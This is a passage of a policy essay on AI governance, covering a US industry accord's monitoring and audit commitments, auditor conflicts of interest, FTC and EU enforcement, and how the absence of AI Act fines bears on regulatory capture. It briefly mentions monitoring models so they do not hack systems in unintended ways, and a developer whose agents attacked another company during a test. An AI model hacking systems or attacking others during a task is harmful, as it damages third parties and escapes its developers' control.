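1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
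2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law one day, but it creates no legal duty now. Trump called it "morally binding". If a signatory ignores its auditor, the Accord gives no one outside the company the power to act.

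On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies to set dates. CNA (2026) reports, from a White House statement, that each company agreed to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it plans to introduce its internal controls by 31 December. The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, but said only that they "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

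Oddly, a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards that the auditor will check. The auditor may help to improve those standards, which would leave it in a poor position to judge them.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points to the same conflict of interest. She objects that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what makes an auditor independent, or how to handle conflicts. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She also warns that a company could choose a narrow scope for its audit and let customers mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system.

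Her company sells AI audits, so it would benefit if the Accord required accredited auditors like itself. But anyone can check her claim against the text, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* likewise notes that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Her remedies, such as minimum qualifications and accreditation, deserve more suspicion than her claim, because they could limit the work to established audit firms when small research organisations may know more about how models behave.

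The Accord may still have some effect, because a dated public promise is easier to check than a general one. On 1 January, journalists and competitors can ask each company who its auditor is. However, no regulator backs the pressure from competitors, whereas one did in the nuclear industry.

### Enforcement under older laws

A regulator can also act against AI developers under laws not written for AI. The Federal Trade Commission has long had the power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices, and it can compel companies to hand over documents. An official there confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, though an investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

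The same power could give the Accord some indirect force. If a signatory told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the agency could treat the statement as deceptive. But the agency might not choose to act, because its chairman serves a president who thinks AI companies should police themselves.

Punishment under this law tends to be slow because the agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It obtains an order and can then seek penalties if the company violates it. In 2012 it finalised a privacy order against Facebook, and in 2019 it penalised the company $5 billion for violating that order. The penalty was far larger than anything SB 53 allows for one violation, but enforcement this slow would be a poor way to stop a dangerous release.

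The EU has used older law in the same way. In January 2026, before it could enforce the AI Act against model developers, the Commission began investigating X under its law on online platforms. Sexual images made with the Grok chatbot had appeared on X (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). That law covers the platform that spreads the images, but it would have been much less useful against a developer whose agents attacked another company during a test.

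### How to read the absence of penalties

Four months after its powers began, the Commission had announced no fines under the AI Act. Corrosive capture could explain this, but the Commission may also still be preparing its first cases, have too few staff, or be getting what it wants by asking.

How strongly the absence of fines suggests capture depends on how quickly an independent agency could have imposed one. When the EU's law on online platforms was new, the Commission opened its first case, against X, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. A captured agency would certainly have fined nobody after four months. If an independent agency would also have fined nobody in 98 cases out of 100, the absence of fines is almost no evidence of capture. By August 2028 that figure might have dropped to 40 in 100, and no fines would then be two and a half times as likely from a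 captured agency as from an independent one.

The Commission also has five years in which to impose a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), so a delay doesn't mean that it has let a company off. Still, even a long silence wouldn't separate capture from a lack of staff, or from good behaviour by developers. Other records could:

| | Corrosive capture | Young agency | Scarce staff | Effective cooperation |
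|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious findings | They have no consequences | They lead to cases that move forward | There are few, because there are few inspections | The developer fixes the problem promptly |
| Changes to rules | Rules get softer after private lobbying | Officials fill gaps as cases reveal them | Officials rely more on self-reporting | Developers accept changes that cost them money |
| Large and small firms | Large firms get more leniency | Officials may start with the simplest cases | Complicated cases against large firms wait | Treatment depends on conduct |
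| Effect of more time or staff | Little changes | Time brings action | New staff bring more inspections | Fines stay rare, and so do violations |

If an agency proved a violation and then ignored it, that would be the strongest evidence of capture, because neither inexperience nor a lack of staff would explain it. Such evidence may be hard to get. Once the Commission has opened proceedings, it can drop them only by a formal decision, which somebody could later ask to see, but if it never opens them, no such decision exists. The reported plan to open cases against OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore important even if neither company pays anything.

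It is often easier to see that rules have been softened than to see why. Before California passed SB 53, legislators cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and kept risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. The Legislature's analysis lists these changes but not who asked for them.

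This looks like corrosive capture, and Carpenter and Moss would want to see the letters and meetings behind it. There may be an innocent explanation: Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, so legislators had reason to write one he would sign. But that doesn't explain why he vetoed the earlier bill.

It is not yet clear whether the Commission treats large and small firms differently. The letters about copyright went to companies that had stayed out of the informal talks. If the Commission has been mild because firms cooperated, this is sensible, since it saves formal powers for firms that don't answer informal questions. But large developers have staff whose job is to attend such talks, and a small company may not have known about them. Settling this requires knowing whether any large developer attended the talks, failed to publish its summary, and received no letter.

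There is some evidence that firms cooperate. The Financial Express reported that in July an EU official told reporters that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public. In November, however, Virkkunen spoke of learning about some cases from the press. These statements could both be true of different incidents, but a regulator that learns of some incidents from the press can't safely assume that cooperation has made penalties unnecessary.

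A lack of staff is also a plausible explanation. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three research and advocacy organisations and several allies urged European leaders to build the capacity to check what developers tell them, because the most demanding duties depend on the developers' own declarations. They also asked the Commission to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. The Commission would struggle to do so without the staff to prove a violation.

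The threat of American retaliation may also make the Commission hesitate. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". If the Commission went easy on developers because it feared American tariffs, this would count as capture only if the developers had asked Washington to apply the pressure. Evidence of such a request would be in the American government's files.
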